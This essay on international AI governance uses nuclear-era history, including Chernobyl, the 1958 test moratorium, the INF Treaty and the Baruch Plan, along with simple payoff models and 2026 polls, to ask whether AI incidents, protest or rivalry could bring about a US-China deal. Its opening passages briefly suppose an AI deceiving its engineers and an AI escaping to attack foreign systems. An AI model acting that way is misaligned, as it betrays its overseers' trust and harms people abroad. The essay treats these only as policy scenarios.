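When a company catches its AI deceiving its engineers, the discovery is alarming, but nobody abroad has been hurt. The company also holds the model, the test records and the expertise to interpret them, much as the Soviet army held the evidence at Sverdlovsk. Its findings may be as circumstantial as those in the AI 2027 memo. And if its government regards the model as a military asset, officials can keep the findings secret, as Gorbachev did with the Soviet biological weapons programme.

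Some kinds of evidence would be harder to dismiss. If an AI escapes and attacks computers in other countries, the victims can examine their own systems. If a finding concerns a model whose weights anyone can download, researchers in Beijing can repeat a Californian experiment. Such a finding is probably the closest AI equivalent to the Swedish detectors that picked up radiation from Chernobyl. But companies usually don't release their most capable models this way, and a government could argue that a fault in a weaker model has nothing to do with its own models.

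Investigators may also fail to explain what went wrong. *Will there be warning shots?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts in 1967. NASA's engineers understood their spacecraft well enough to identify the faults and correct them. AI researchers often cannot do this for a model, so even after an undeniable incident they might not find a practical repair. A patch or a promise to report incidents would be easier to accept than a pause, which would reduce the leading country's chance of winning the AI race.

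### Would an AI warning shot change policy?

Many proposals for AI treaties assume that a visible AI incident would bring rival powers to negotiate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) opens with a story in which countries shut down a dangerous AI system and delete every copy. The American and Chinese governments recognise the incident as an early sign of worse to come and agree to restrict new training runs. *Preparing for a warning shot*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a reason to expect something like this: governments are bad at acting on predictions, and an incident lets them respond to a failure that has already happened. Pauses and mandatory oversight might then become open to political discussion.

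Another essay, *Warning Shots*, cites Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957, as proof that a single shock can transform institutions. Sputnik did transform American institutions, but the new ones included a space agency and a military research agency, both created to compete with the Soviet Union, which shows that a shock that reveals a technology's power can speed up a race.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model. It argues that a catastrophe would hurt the leader and the follower equally, so the harm makes no difference when a government compares leading with following. To use invented numbers, suppose that reaching superintelligence first is worth 100, coming second is worth nothing, and whoever builds it runs a 30% risk of a catastrophe that would harm each side by 200. The expected loss is 60, so coming first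 is worth 40 and coming second is worth −60. If a warning shot convinces both sides that the harm would be 400, the values fall to −20 and −120. The gap is still 100, so a government that expects its rival to race has as much reason to race as before.

The advantage of being first even grows if each government trusts its own engineers more than the rival's. If it sees a 20% risk from its own AI and a 40% risk from the rival's, the warning shot raises that advantage from 140 to 180. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* therefore predicts that a warning shot will matter only if it is severe enough to change the payoffs, for instance by leading governments to impose liability on developers.

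This is too pessimistic if a mutual pause is available. Suppose a pause is worth 0 to both sides. In the first example, coming first was worth 40 before the warning shot, so each side preferred it to a pause. Afterwards it is worth −20, so each side prefers a pause and has a reason to negotiate, even if it still fears pausing alone. In the second example, where each side thinks its own AI is safer, coming first is still worth 20 after the warning shot, so neither side wants to pause. Whether an incident leads to negotiation may therefore depend largely on whether it discredits one company's methods or everyone's.

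*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a 2026 essay, examines what an incident would need to provoke an effective response. Among other things, it would have to be sudden and surprising, and people would have to blame AI for it and turn against further AI development. According to the essay, the usual candidates fall short. Investigators might never establish that AI had helped to design a pandemic virus. Impressive AI weapons would attract investment. After a cyberattack on a power grid or water supply, companies would offer AI as the best defence, and a series of gradually worsening attacks might never feel like a turning point. AI differs here from CFCs, which nobody in 1987 proposed as a remedy for ozone loss, because more AI will be an obvious answer to many AI accidents. The essay leaves escaped and misaligned systems, the most important case in the scenarios, for later work.

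*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that a disaster works as a warning only for people who already understand what it would mean. According to Hatz, several scholars contrast the present disagreement about AI's risks with the shared alarm that followed Hiroshima. Campaigners can try to prepare the public by publicising smaller incidents, but *The AI Safety community*, an essay on LessWrong, points out that they may then seem to be raising false alarms. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, suggests staging convincing demonstrations under controlled conditions. A demonstration that both governments helped to design would be harder for either to dismiss as a trick.

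It may be most realistic to prepare for an agreement like the one that followed Chernobyl. Two governments could promise to tell each other quickly when an AI escapes or attacks foreign systems, without either giving up its place in the AI race. They would first have to agree on what counts as an incident. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) reports that existing rules and databases differ on whether someone must have been harmed and whether near misses count. Aviation rules already require countries to investigate serious near misses, without assigning blame. Whether near misses count matters more for misalignment than it did for reactors, because a company that discovers a deceptive AI before it does harm will have only a near miss to report.

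## Mass protest, the 1958 test moratorium and the 1987 missile treaty

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15. Fallout landed on inhabited islands and on a Japanese tuna boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, whose radio operator died that September. Like the Chernobyl fallout, it crossed borders and was hard to deny, but it also started a mass campaign for a particular agreement, a halt to nuclear testing. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt a month after the test. By August 1955 more than 30 million people in Japan had signed petitions against hydrogen bombs.

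The 1958 test moratorium and the 1987 missile treaty are the two best historical cases for the view that public anger could bring about an AI deal. The nuclear powers stopped testing in November 1958, more than four years after the Bravo test. A second wave of protest, against new missiles in Europe, peaked in 1983, four years before the treaty that removed them.

### The fallout campaign

Much of the fear centred on strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear explosions. The body treats it like calcium, so it passes from grass to cows' milk and then into children's bones and teeth. Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president in 1956, proposed ending hydrogen bomb tests and lost heavily to Dwight Eisenhower. But in the spring of 1957 Gallup found that 63% of Americans favoured stopping tests if every other country did. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, known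 as SANE, introduced itself that November with a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times*. By the following summer it had about 25,000 members. In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing from more than 9,000 scientists.

The baby-tooth survey, the campaign's best-remembered project, began too late to cause the moratorium. Volunteers in St. Louis started collecting baby teeth in December 1958, a month after testing had stopped, to measure the strontium-90 in them. The first results, which showed levels rising with the tests of the 1950s, appeared in November 1961, when both countries were testing again. The survey may have helped build support for the 1963 test ban treaty.

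### Eisenhower's reasons for stopping

American officials worried about public opinion well before they agreed to stop nuclear testing. A *Memorandum to the President* of 14 February 1958 warned that a halt was widely seen as "forced from a reluctant United States by the pressure of righteous world opinion". It recommended a new approach to regain the initiative and, if Washington decided to stop testing, to get as much as possible from Moscow in return.

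In late March, American intelligence expected the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to announce a halt to nuclear tests within days. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation with the President*, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles suggested that Eisenhower announce a two-year suspension of his own, to begin after the coming American test series. Dulles argued that "good world opinion was vital to our cause in the long run". Defence officials and the Atomic Energy Commission objected, and Dulles dropped the idea.

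Khrushchev's government announced its halt to nuclear testing on 31 March. Eisenhower (1958), in *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R*, pointed out that the Soviet Union had just finished an intense series of tests, and complained that it promised "in bold headlines" to stop and added "in small type" that it might start again. His staff were thinking about publicity too. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the drafting of the letter records that his press secretary proposed a United Nations conference on a test ban and that Eisenhower thought this might "make Khrushchev squirm", but the letter did not include the proposal.

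By the summer of 1958, Eisenhower expected to give way. *Memorandum of Conversation Between President Eisenhower and Secretary of State Dulles*, by Dulles's assistant Greene (1958), records that the two men discussed growing pressure in American foreign relations to end testing on 10 July. Eisenhower wanted to tell the Atomic Energy Commission to add any tests it needed to the current series, because he would probably have to make a political decision soon. In August he told the physicist Edward Teller, who opposed a ban, that world opinion was more powerful than thermonuclear weapons in obliging the United States to follow certain policies.

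These records are unusually good evidence that protest affected a decision. They date from before the outcome, most are private, and they show the president and his secretary of state worrying about public opinion as they decided. But the two men mostly discussed foreign opinion. SANE's members could vote against Eisenhower's party, while the Japanese and Indian publics mattered because Washington and Moscow were competing for their goodwill. Khrushchev faced no free protest at home, but this competition gave him a reason to stop testing first.

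Eisenhower had other reasons besides public opinion. In April his science advisers had concluded that the United States would keep its lead if both sides stopped testing. Experts from both blocs met in Geneva in July and August and agreed that about 180 monitoring stations could detect most nuclear explosions. On 22 August, the day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to suspend tests for a year from the opening of treaty talks on 31 October. The United States then tested more than 30 devices in Nevada before the deadline. The Soviet Union conducted its last two tests before pausing in the first days of November.

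The State Department had favoured a 36-month suspension that would lapse after 12 months unless the two sides were making satisfactory progress on installing an inspection system. The actual moratorium had no treaty, inspectors or monitoring stations. Each government had said that it would not test while the other refrained. At the end of 1959, Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though it did not. The Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and the United States followed two weeks later.

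Protest therefore contributed to serious talks and a voluntary pause of almost three years, but not to a binding limit.

### The marches against new missiles

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began aiming a new three-warhead missile, the SS-20, at Western Europe. In December 1979 NATO decided both to install 572 American missiles in Western Europe from 1983 and to offer Moscow talks on reducing both sides' weapons. The offer came before the mass protests, but European governments had wanted it partly because they expected opposition at home.

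In the autumn of 1981, by common estimates, 250,000 or more people marched in Bonn, about as many in London, and around 400,000 in Amsterdam.

The American campaign had a slightly different aim, a US–Soviet agreement to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, by the historian Lawrence Wittner, describes how Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher, launched it. On 12 June 1982 the campaign brought 750,000 people to New York, according to *Nuclear Freeze Campaign*, a Macmillan textbook caption, and other estimates reach a million. That year voters backed a freeze in nine of the ten states that held referendums on it.

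A *New York Times*/CBS poll in May 1982 found that 72% of Americans favoured a nuclear freeze, but most opposed one that would leave the Soviet Union stronger. Congress was equally cautious. A freeze resolution failed in the House of Representatives by two votes in August 1982, but a non-binding version passed by 278 to 149 on 4 May 1983. Three weeks later the House voted to fund the MX, a new long-range missile. The Senate set the freeze aside in October.

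### The zero option and the walkout

President Ronald Reagan's administration took office in 1981 with little interest in arms talks. Wittner, in *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, dates the first signs of the protests' effect to early that year, when West European leaders pressed Washington to resume negotiations on medium-range missiles and Reagan's officials divided sharply over how to respond. On 18 November, five weeks after the Bonn march, Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its new missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped the SS-20 and two older types. Talks opened in Geneva on 30 November.

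Some of the plan's supporters in the Pentagon expected Moscow to refuse, since it would be giving up existing missiles in exchange for planned ones, and Moscow did. In December 1982 the new Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, offered to keep only as many missiles in Europe as Britain and France had if the Americans installed none.

In March 1983 West Germany elected Helmut Kohl's conservatives, who supported the missiles, and in June Margaret Thatcher defeated a Labour Party that had promised to give up British nuclear weapons. In October, by some counts, nearly three million people protested against the missiles across Western Europe, including about 550,000 in The Hague. The first American cruise missiles reached England in mid-November. On 22 November the West German parliament approved deployment, and the next day the Soviet delegation walked out of the Geneva talks. An article in The Nation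 that celebrates the movement acknowledges that activists had lost the fight over deployment.

### From the walkout to the treaty

For more than a year the two governments had no nuclear arms talks. Reagan won 49 states in November 1984 against Walter Mondale, whose party had put the freeze in its platform. In January 1985, two months before Gorbachev took power, Moscow agreed to new talks that would also cover space weapons. Gorbachev and Reagan came close to a missile deal at Reykjavik in October 1986, but Gorbachev would not sign it without restrictions on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's planned shield against missiles. He dropped that condition on 28 February 1987, and in July he also agreed to give up the SS-20s in Asia.

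Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. It banned all land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and each country's inspectors had monitored the other. The treaty was binding, had strong verification, and went much further than anything that followed Castle Bravo or Chernobyl. It lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of cheating.

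### Who deserves the credit?

Wittner and the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf give protest a large share of the credit. In *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation*, Knopf (1998) used case studies and a statistical analysis of American willingness to enter strategic arms talks during the Cold War. He found that protest was a significant source of US decisions to seek such talks. This claim is narrower than The Nation's, that "in some respects the peace movement owns" the INF Treaty, because Knopf's result concerns what one government wanted, and the treaty also needed Soviet consent. In *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, Knopf (2018) looked for "possible indirect connections" between the two.

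Thatcher and many of Reagan's former officials credited Western firmness instead. In their account, Moscow negotiated seriously only after the missiles arrived, because until then it hoped that the protesters would stop them without any Soviet concessions. Others give most of the credit to Gorbachev, who wanted better relations with the West and to relieve a strained economy.

Each explanation fits some stages of the story better than others:

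| Turning point | Protest | Western firmness | Gorbachev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reagan proposes zero and talks open, November 1981 | Strong: allies facing protest pressed for talks | Weak | None; not yet in power |
| American missiles arrive and Moscow walks out, November 1983 | None: the protesters lost | Mixed: NATO got its missiles and lost the talks | None |
| Moscow agrees to new talks, January 1985 | Weak: the marches had shrunk | Strong | None |
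| Moscow drops its condition on SDI and gives up its missiles, 1987 | Some, through ideas | Some: the West had missiles to trade | Strong |

The protests peaked in 1983, four years before the treaty, which is a serious problem for the view that they led directly to it. The campaign group NuclearBan.US argues in *Economic Pressures and the INF Treaty* that protest changed nothing in US nuclear policy between 1981 and 1984, and that the American movement nearly disappeared after Reagan's re-election. It points instead to the boycott and divestment campaigns of the later 1980s against companies that worked on nuclear weapons. But these campaigns put pressure on American firms, while the decisive concessions of 1987 were Soviet. The claim that nothing changed also goes too far, because by the end of 1981 Reagan had opened talks and made the offer that became the basis of the treaty.

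Timing is also a problem for the view that firmness produced the treaty. The Soviets first responded to the American missiles by leaving the talks and installing more missiles in Eastern Europe. They took more than three years to agree to a separate deal on medium-range weapons, and by then Gorbachev had come to power. Still, the deployment probably did matter to him. He later compared the Pershing II, which could reach Soviet targets within minutes, to a pistol held to his country's head. Without the American missiles, the West would also have had much less to offer in return for the SS-20s.

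Gorbachev is the best explanation for why the treaty came in 1987. Western activists and scientists had some influence on him, and he wrote that his "new thinking" had absorbed the conclusions of antiwar organisations and of doctors' and scientists' movements. In mid-February 1987 the Soviet physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov argued at a Moscow forum attended by foreign scientists and peace activists that the Soviet Union should stop making arms cuts conditional on limits to the US Strategic Defense Initiative. Gorbachev dropped the condition two weeks later. The timing is consistent with the forum having influenced him, but this was persuasion by experts rather than pressure from mass protest, and a Soviet leader who did not want a deal could have ignored it.

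Historians who credit the protest movement and those who dismiss it both have reasons to exaggerate. Peterson (2011), in *Peace through strength*, warns that former members' memoirs dominate the history of the freeze, while historians of Reagan largely dismiss the political threat it posed to him. Peterson counts the credit Wittner gives the movement among the resulting imbalances. A fair reading is that protest helped produce an offer, the deployment gave it value, and Gorbachev accepted it. Protest contributed most to getting talks started, which is also where Knopf's evidence is strongest.

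### How protest affects negotiations

Elections did little to turn protest into policy in these cases, since Stevenson, Mondale and the Labour Party all lost. But politicians may adjust their policies before an election to keep an issue from growing. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, later told Wittner that the White House had seen the freeze as a serious threat to its weapons budget and to the 1984 campaign. Reagan made a conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union in January 1984, although the war scare of the previous autumn had also given him a reason to do so.

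Allied governments were more effective. NATO could install its missiles only where a host country agreed, so a frightened Dutch or German cabinet could withhold consent that Washington needed. Congress had similar power because it controlled funding. In 1983 some moderate Democrats voted for the MX missile in exchange for a promise of more flexible American proposals in the talks on long-range missiles, but those talks stopped in December without an agreement.

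A government may also make an offer mainly for show and later be unable to withdraw it. When Gorbachev accepted the zero option, Henry Kissinger, Richard Nixon and Bernard Rogers, who had just retired as NATO's commander, objected that Europe needed the American missiles even if the SS-20s were removed, but Reagan could hardly reject his own proposal. With AI, a president under pressure from voters might offer Beijing an ambitious mutual pause, expecting it to refuse, and a later Chinese leader might then accept.

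### Why protest on one side can delay a deal

The Soviet Union had no independent protest movement comparable to the West's. Macmillan's caption mentions that people marched there too, but the state organised huge rallies against American missiles. When a small independent group in Moscow called for trust between the Soviet Union and the United States in June 1982, the authorities harassed its members and put one of its founders in a psychiatric hospital. Andropov therefore faced no domestic campaign for concessions, and could hope to get what he wanted through the Western one.

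The bargaining model shows how this can delay a deal. With its original numbers, the rival accepts any share of the prize above 0.15, and the leader offers up to 0.25. Suppose the rival sees an even chance that protesters will soon force the leader to hand over half the prize. If they fail, the rival can still settle for 0.15. Waiting is then worth about 0.33 to the rival (half of 0.50 plus half of 0.15), more than a leader who expects to survive the protests will offer. The rival refuses until the protests end, and if they fail, a deal becomes possible again. This roughly matches what happened between 1981 and 1985, though it doesn't explain why Moscow stayed away from talks for over a year after the protests had failed.

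A campaign can reduce this problem by demanding that both sides stop together, as the freeze campaign did, but some of the problem remains if only one government has to listen. A freeze in 1982 would also have left the Soviet SS-20s in place while NATO had no comparable missiles in Western Europe.

### American opinion and protest on AI in 2026

Americans are about as worried about AI as they were about nuclear weapons in 1982. In February, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). In June, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021 (Pew Research Center, *Young adults concerned about AI*, 2026). In a September poll of 2,140 adults, majorities of both parties, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, said AI was developing too fast (Labow,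 *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

Most people want AI companies to slow down or stop, and more favor slowing than stopping. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 30% said American companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and another 47% said they should slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that more people favored slowing than stopping. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But more respondents worried about people using AI to do harm (52%) than about autonomous AI agents doing it (33%), and a deal to prevent misalignment addresses only the second danger.

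Support for slowing AI, like support for the freeze, weakens when a rival might gain. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. The same people were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries. Concern about falling behind may be less widespread than politicians assume. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults called it very or extremely important to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. President Trump has cited Chinese competition as a reason not to slow down, and 67% disapproved of his handling of AI.

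This opinion has no obvious party to represent it, whereas in 1984 a major party supported the nuclear freeze. Labow reports that 23% trust the Democrats more on AI, 21% trust the Republicans more, and 39% trust neither.

Protests against AI are still small. On 20 October 2026 a new organisation, Irreplaceable, held a national walkout to "freeze AI", with rallies in 50 cities and on college campuses. About two dozen people came to OpenAI's office in San Francisco, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reported dozens at one New York campus. In London, PauseAI, a group that wants a moratorium on advanced AI, held a rally on 21 November. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) puts attendance at around 1,000, while Anadolu's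 *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* (2026) reports hundreds. Another march, on 5 December, drew hundreds.

The new movement may grow faster than these numbers suggest, because it can draw on existing organisations. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists partners including a nurses' union, the consumer group Public Citizen and the climate group Sunrise Movement. A broad coalition also brings many separate grievances. Some of the San Francisco protesters carried signs about the water that datacentres use. In UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026), 65% of respondents opposed building a datacentre in their own community, and their reasons included land use, electricity bills and distrust of AI.

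As in AI 2027, politicians can respond to much of this anger without negotiating abroad. A state or a town can refuse a building permit, and Congress can protect jobs. The October walkout mainly called on Congress to act. The freeze campaign, by contrast, wanted something that Washington could deliver only with Moscow's agreement, so its supporters had to care about negotiations.

### Chinese opinion

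Surveys in China show much more enthusiasm for AI. Qian (2026), in *Boarding China's Last Bus*, cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which found that more than 85% of Chinese respondents saw AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with fewer than 45% of Americans. Xinhua's *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026) gives a lower figure of 69% from a different survey, though Xinhua is state media and has an interest in the result. Qian doubts that "enthusiasm" is the right word, because people who lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s learned that adapting was the only permissible response to upheaval, and outsiders can mistake their fear for optimism.

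Answers to more detailed questions are mixed. In *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey in nine countries, Chinese respondents' agreement on a seven-point scale averaged 5.2 for statements about AI's benefits, 4.6 for statements about its risks, and 5.5 for the view that machines must never decide on life and death without human control. An older survey of students at elite Chinese universities gives less reason to hope that fear of misalignment will spread there. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Survey*, the students ranked misaligned AI as the least likely of the listed causes of human extinction, although they tended to think that safe AI requires cooperation with the United States. A fuller account of the same *Survey* reports that 85.3% wanted the government to regulate AI, but only 5.65% supported a six-month pause on all research into large models.

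Jobs are the more likely source of pressure. PBS News' *Workers in China worry over being replaced* (2026) described workers' fears in August, and *AI Fears Rise in China Over Robots and Job Security* (Wong, 2026) reported in October that anxiety about automation was overtaking concern about the environment. Chinese citizens cannot freely organise a national campaign, but the government sometimes reacts to public anger. In November 2022 people in several cities protested against Covid lockdowns. Within weeks the government dropped most of its restrictions, which a fast-spreading variant and a weak economy were already making hard to maintain.

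Beijing has begun to respond to pressure over AI and jobs. Farquharson (2026), in *China’s AI Jobs Problem*, reports that in guidelines dated 23 October the State Council, China's cabinet, told local governments to be careful about how far and how fast they introduce AI in labour-intensive industries. He thinks officials had not previously called so clearly for slower adoption, though the government still strongly favours spreading AI through the economy. Slower adoption in factories need not slow Chinese laboratories' work on stronger models, so pressure over jobs gives Beijing little reason to negotiate with Washington.

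## Fear of falling behind, from the Baruch Plan to the 1972 missile treaties

A government under little pressure from its own public may still want a deal because it is losing the race. China is in that position in AI 2027, where the United States turns down its offers. In the bargaining model, a rival that expects to lose will accept a smaller share, but a leader that expects to win demands a larger one, so fear on one side doesn't make the other side more willing to deal. The early nuclear rivalry is a good test of this. Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1946, when only the Americans had the bomb, failed, but the talks that began in 1969, when the Soviets were drawing level, produced two binding limits.

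### The American offer of 1946

Few American officials expected their nuclear monopoly to last. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had directed wartime research, thought the Soviet Union might have a bomb in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought 20 years was more likely. In January 1946 the United Nations created a commission to bring atomic energy under international control, and the American government had to decide what to propose.

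A panel of consultants led by David Lilienthal, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as its technical expert, proposed an international authority that would own or run every dangerous part of the nuclear industry, from uranium mines to large reactors. The consultants did not trust inspection alone, because the same plants could make fuel for power stations and material for bombs, and inspectors at a national plant would have to guess what its owners intended. If only the authority could lawfully run such plants, any such plant run by someone else would be a violation, whatever its purpose.

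Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, presented a version of this plan to the commission on 14 June. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he said the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and share its know-how only after the authority was working and governments had agreed on punishments for violators. The authority would take over in stages, and one of its first tasks would be to survey the world's uranium and thorium. Baruch also insisted that no country should be able to veto punishment in the Security Council. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* traces this demand to Baruch himself, since the consultants' report had left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of Moscow.

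Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. They would work out inspection and penalties afterwards, and the veto would stay.

Each proposal would have required the other side to take the larger risk first. Foreigners would survey Soviet territory under Baruch's plan while the Americans still had their bombs. The United States would destroy its bombs under Gromyko's plan before it knew whether the Soviet Union would admit inspectors. The Americans had sent most of their wartime army home, and Bush argued that giving up the bomb in one step would leave the Soviets, with their large armies, in the stronger position. The consultants assured Washington that if the system broke down partway, the working plants and the practical experience would still be in the United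 States, which was unlikely to reassure Moscow.

### Why the Soviet Union chose to catch up

In August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan, Stalin ordered a crash programme to build an atomic bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, a commentary on documents from Stalin's files, finds that he and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the negotiations closely. In October 1946 a scientific adviser warned that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. A few weeks later Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies, but placed them under the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The commentary cautions that this does not mean he thought an agreement possible or desirable. He also wanted to keep the Americans from gaining politically from their atomic monopoly, and a respectable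 counterproposal helped him do so.

In a more revealing private conversation the same month, the Soviet diplomat A. A. Sobolev told one of Baruch's aides that Moscow was not interested in the plan and wanted to pursue its own policies "without any interference or control from the outside". The aide concluded that even a halt to American bomb production would not persuade the Soviets to accept inspection. Four decades later, Gromyko wrote with hindsight that Stalin would certainly not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his.

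The commission approved a report based on the American plan on 31 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto kept it from going further. In 1947 Moscow offered to combine national ownership of nuclear plants with periodic inspections, but most of the commission thought the inspections too weak. A French adviser to the talks later wrote in the IAEA Bulletin (1986) that the Soviet scheme was very similar to the later Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the commission's work stopped that November.

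Researchers who look to this episode for lessons about AI mostly blame the Baruch Plan's terms for its failure. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance and that any AI proposal that locks in one country's lead will look unfair to its rivals. Zaidi and Dafoe put more weight on sovereignty, secrecy and domestic politics. Better terms might not have helped much. The Soviet Union feared inferiority, but instead of negotiating it could spend a few years catching up. Any agreement that stopped both sides where they stood would have removed that option.

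The Americans offered a deal because they expected to lose their lead eventually, but they did not expect to lose it soon enough to be willing to give up their bombs first.

### Glassboro, 1967

By the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each devastate the other, and the arms race had spread to anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, defences meant to shoot down incoming warheads. In December 1966 the Defense Department's *Production and Deployment of the NIKE-X* (1966), a draft memorandum for President Lyndon Johnson, warned that the Soviet Union had started building an ABM system around Moscow. The Soviet Union was also putting long-range missiles into protected silos faster than American intelligence had forecast a year earlier.

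Johnson was paying for a war in Vietnam and a large domestic programme, and did not want a missile defence race as well. But *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) explains that he feared conservatives would punish him if the United States held back alone. A limit on both sides would solve that problem. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, also had a strategic reason to want one. If one side built defences, the other would build more missiles to overwhelm them, leaving both poorer and no safer. In June 1967 McNamara said, "What an insane road we are both following" (National Security Archive 2021).

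That month Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in Glassboro, New Jersey. Over lunch McNamara argued for limits on missile defence. *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)* reports that Kosygin took this as a proposal to restrict defences while the race in offensive weapons went on, and asked what mankind could hope to gain from it. He said he would agree if the Americans would consider offensive and defensive weapons together. McNamara and Johnson replied that they had meant exactly that.

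The Americans still did not get a date for talks. Two days later Johnson asked when and where McNamara could meet Soviet officials. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records Kosygin's answer that talk of cutting military budgets was academic while the United States was spending more than $20 billion on Vietnam. He also wanted to settle the Middle East first. *Time* reported that Gromyko, by then foreign minister, told the lunch party that the Soviet Union needed missile defence against American missiles.

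At Glassboro, Kosygin refused to limit missile defences without also limiting offensive weapons, though accounts often say only that he rejected limits on defence. His position made sense for the weaker side. The United States had 1,054 land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and 656 missiles on submarines. If the Soviets had given up their defences that summer, they would have had nothing to stop this larger force.

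Three years later the two governments had swapped positions. The United States had added no missile launchers since 1967. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, which reprints a State Department history, puts the Soviet force at about 1,000 ICBMs in late 1969, growing by some 200 a year. In December 1970 Moscow formally proposed an agreement on missile defence alone. *Nixon and Arms Control* explains that this would have let the Soviets keep modernising their missiles. Washington now insisted on including offensive weapons. Moscow had changed its position on whether to negotiate defence and offence together, but both times it asked for limits where it was behind.

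### The Senate and the Safeguard system

In September 1967 the Johnson administration announced a thin ABM system, Sentinel, which it justified mainly as protection against China. On 24 June 1968 the Senate refused to delay it, and three days later Gromyko said that Moscow was ready for talks. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia that August postponed the talks, which opened in Helsinki in November 1969 under President Richard Nixon.

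Nixon had promised voters that he would restore American superiority. In March 1969 his defence secretary, Melvin Laird, proposed a new ABM system called Safeguard, with a dozen sites. Laird and his deputy, David Packard, expected American electronics and computing to produce far better defences than the Soviets could build. Many senators disagreed that such defences were needed. In August the Senate split 50–50 over money for the first phase, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie in Safeguard's favour.

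Maurer shows that the fight, though narrowly won, convinced Laird and Packard that Congress would not pay for twelve sites any time soon. They came to favour a strict treaty that would hold the Soviets to roughly the two sites Congress had approved. The State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency already wanted a strict treaty because they thought missile defences made war more likely. In April 1970 the United States proposed one or two sites for each side, and the Soviets accepted the principle at once.

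Laird and Packard soon regretted it. That summer's Senate debate suggested that Congress might fund more sites if they protected missile silos in the Midwest, so in 1971 the Pentagon began asking for four American sites to one Soviet site. The American delegation spent most of a year on this demand and eventually came down to two to one. Moscow held out for equal numbers. Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, decided that the Soviets would accept nothing else.

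The United States was ahead in missile defence but offered equal limits, mainly because its leaders doubted that Congress would let them use the lead. The Pentagon lost interest in equal limits as that doubt faded.

### What each side kept in 1972

Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The ABM Treaty, which had no expiry date, allowed each country two defensive sites with 100 launchers at each, as *SALT Treaties* sets out. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. The Interim Agreement froze offensive missile launchers for five years. People often call the talks and the Interim Agreement SALT I, short for Strategic Arms Limitation Talks.

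The offensive figures come from the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*.

| Weapon | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM silos | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine missile tubes in 1972 | 656 | 740 |
| Most submarine tubes allowed | 710 | 950 |
| Most modern missile submarines allowed | 44 | 62 |
| ABM sites allowed | 2 | 2 |
| Long-range bombers | No limit; ahead | No limit |
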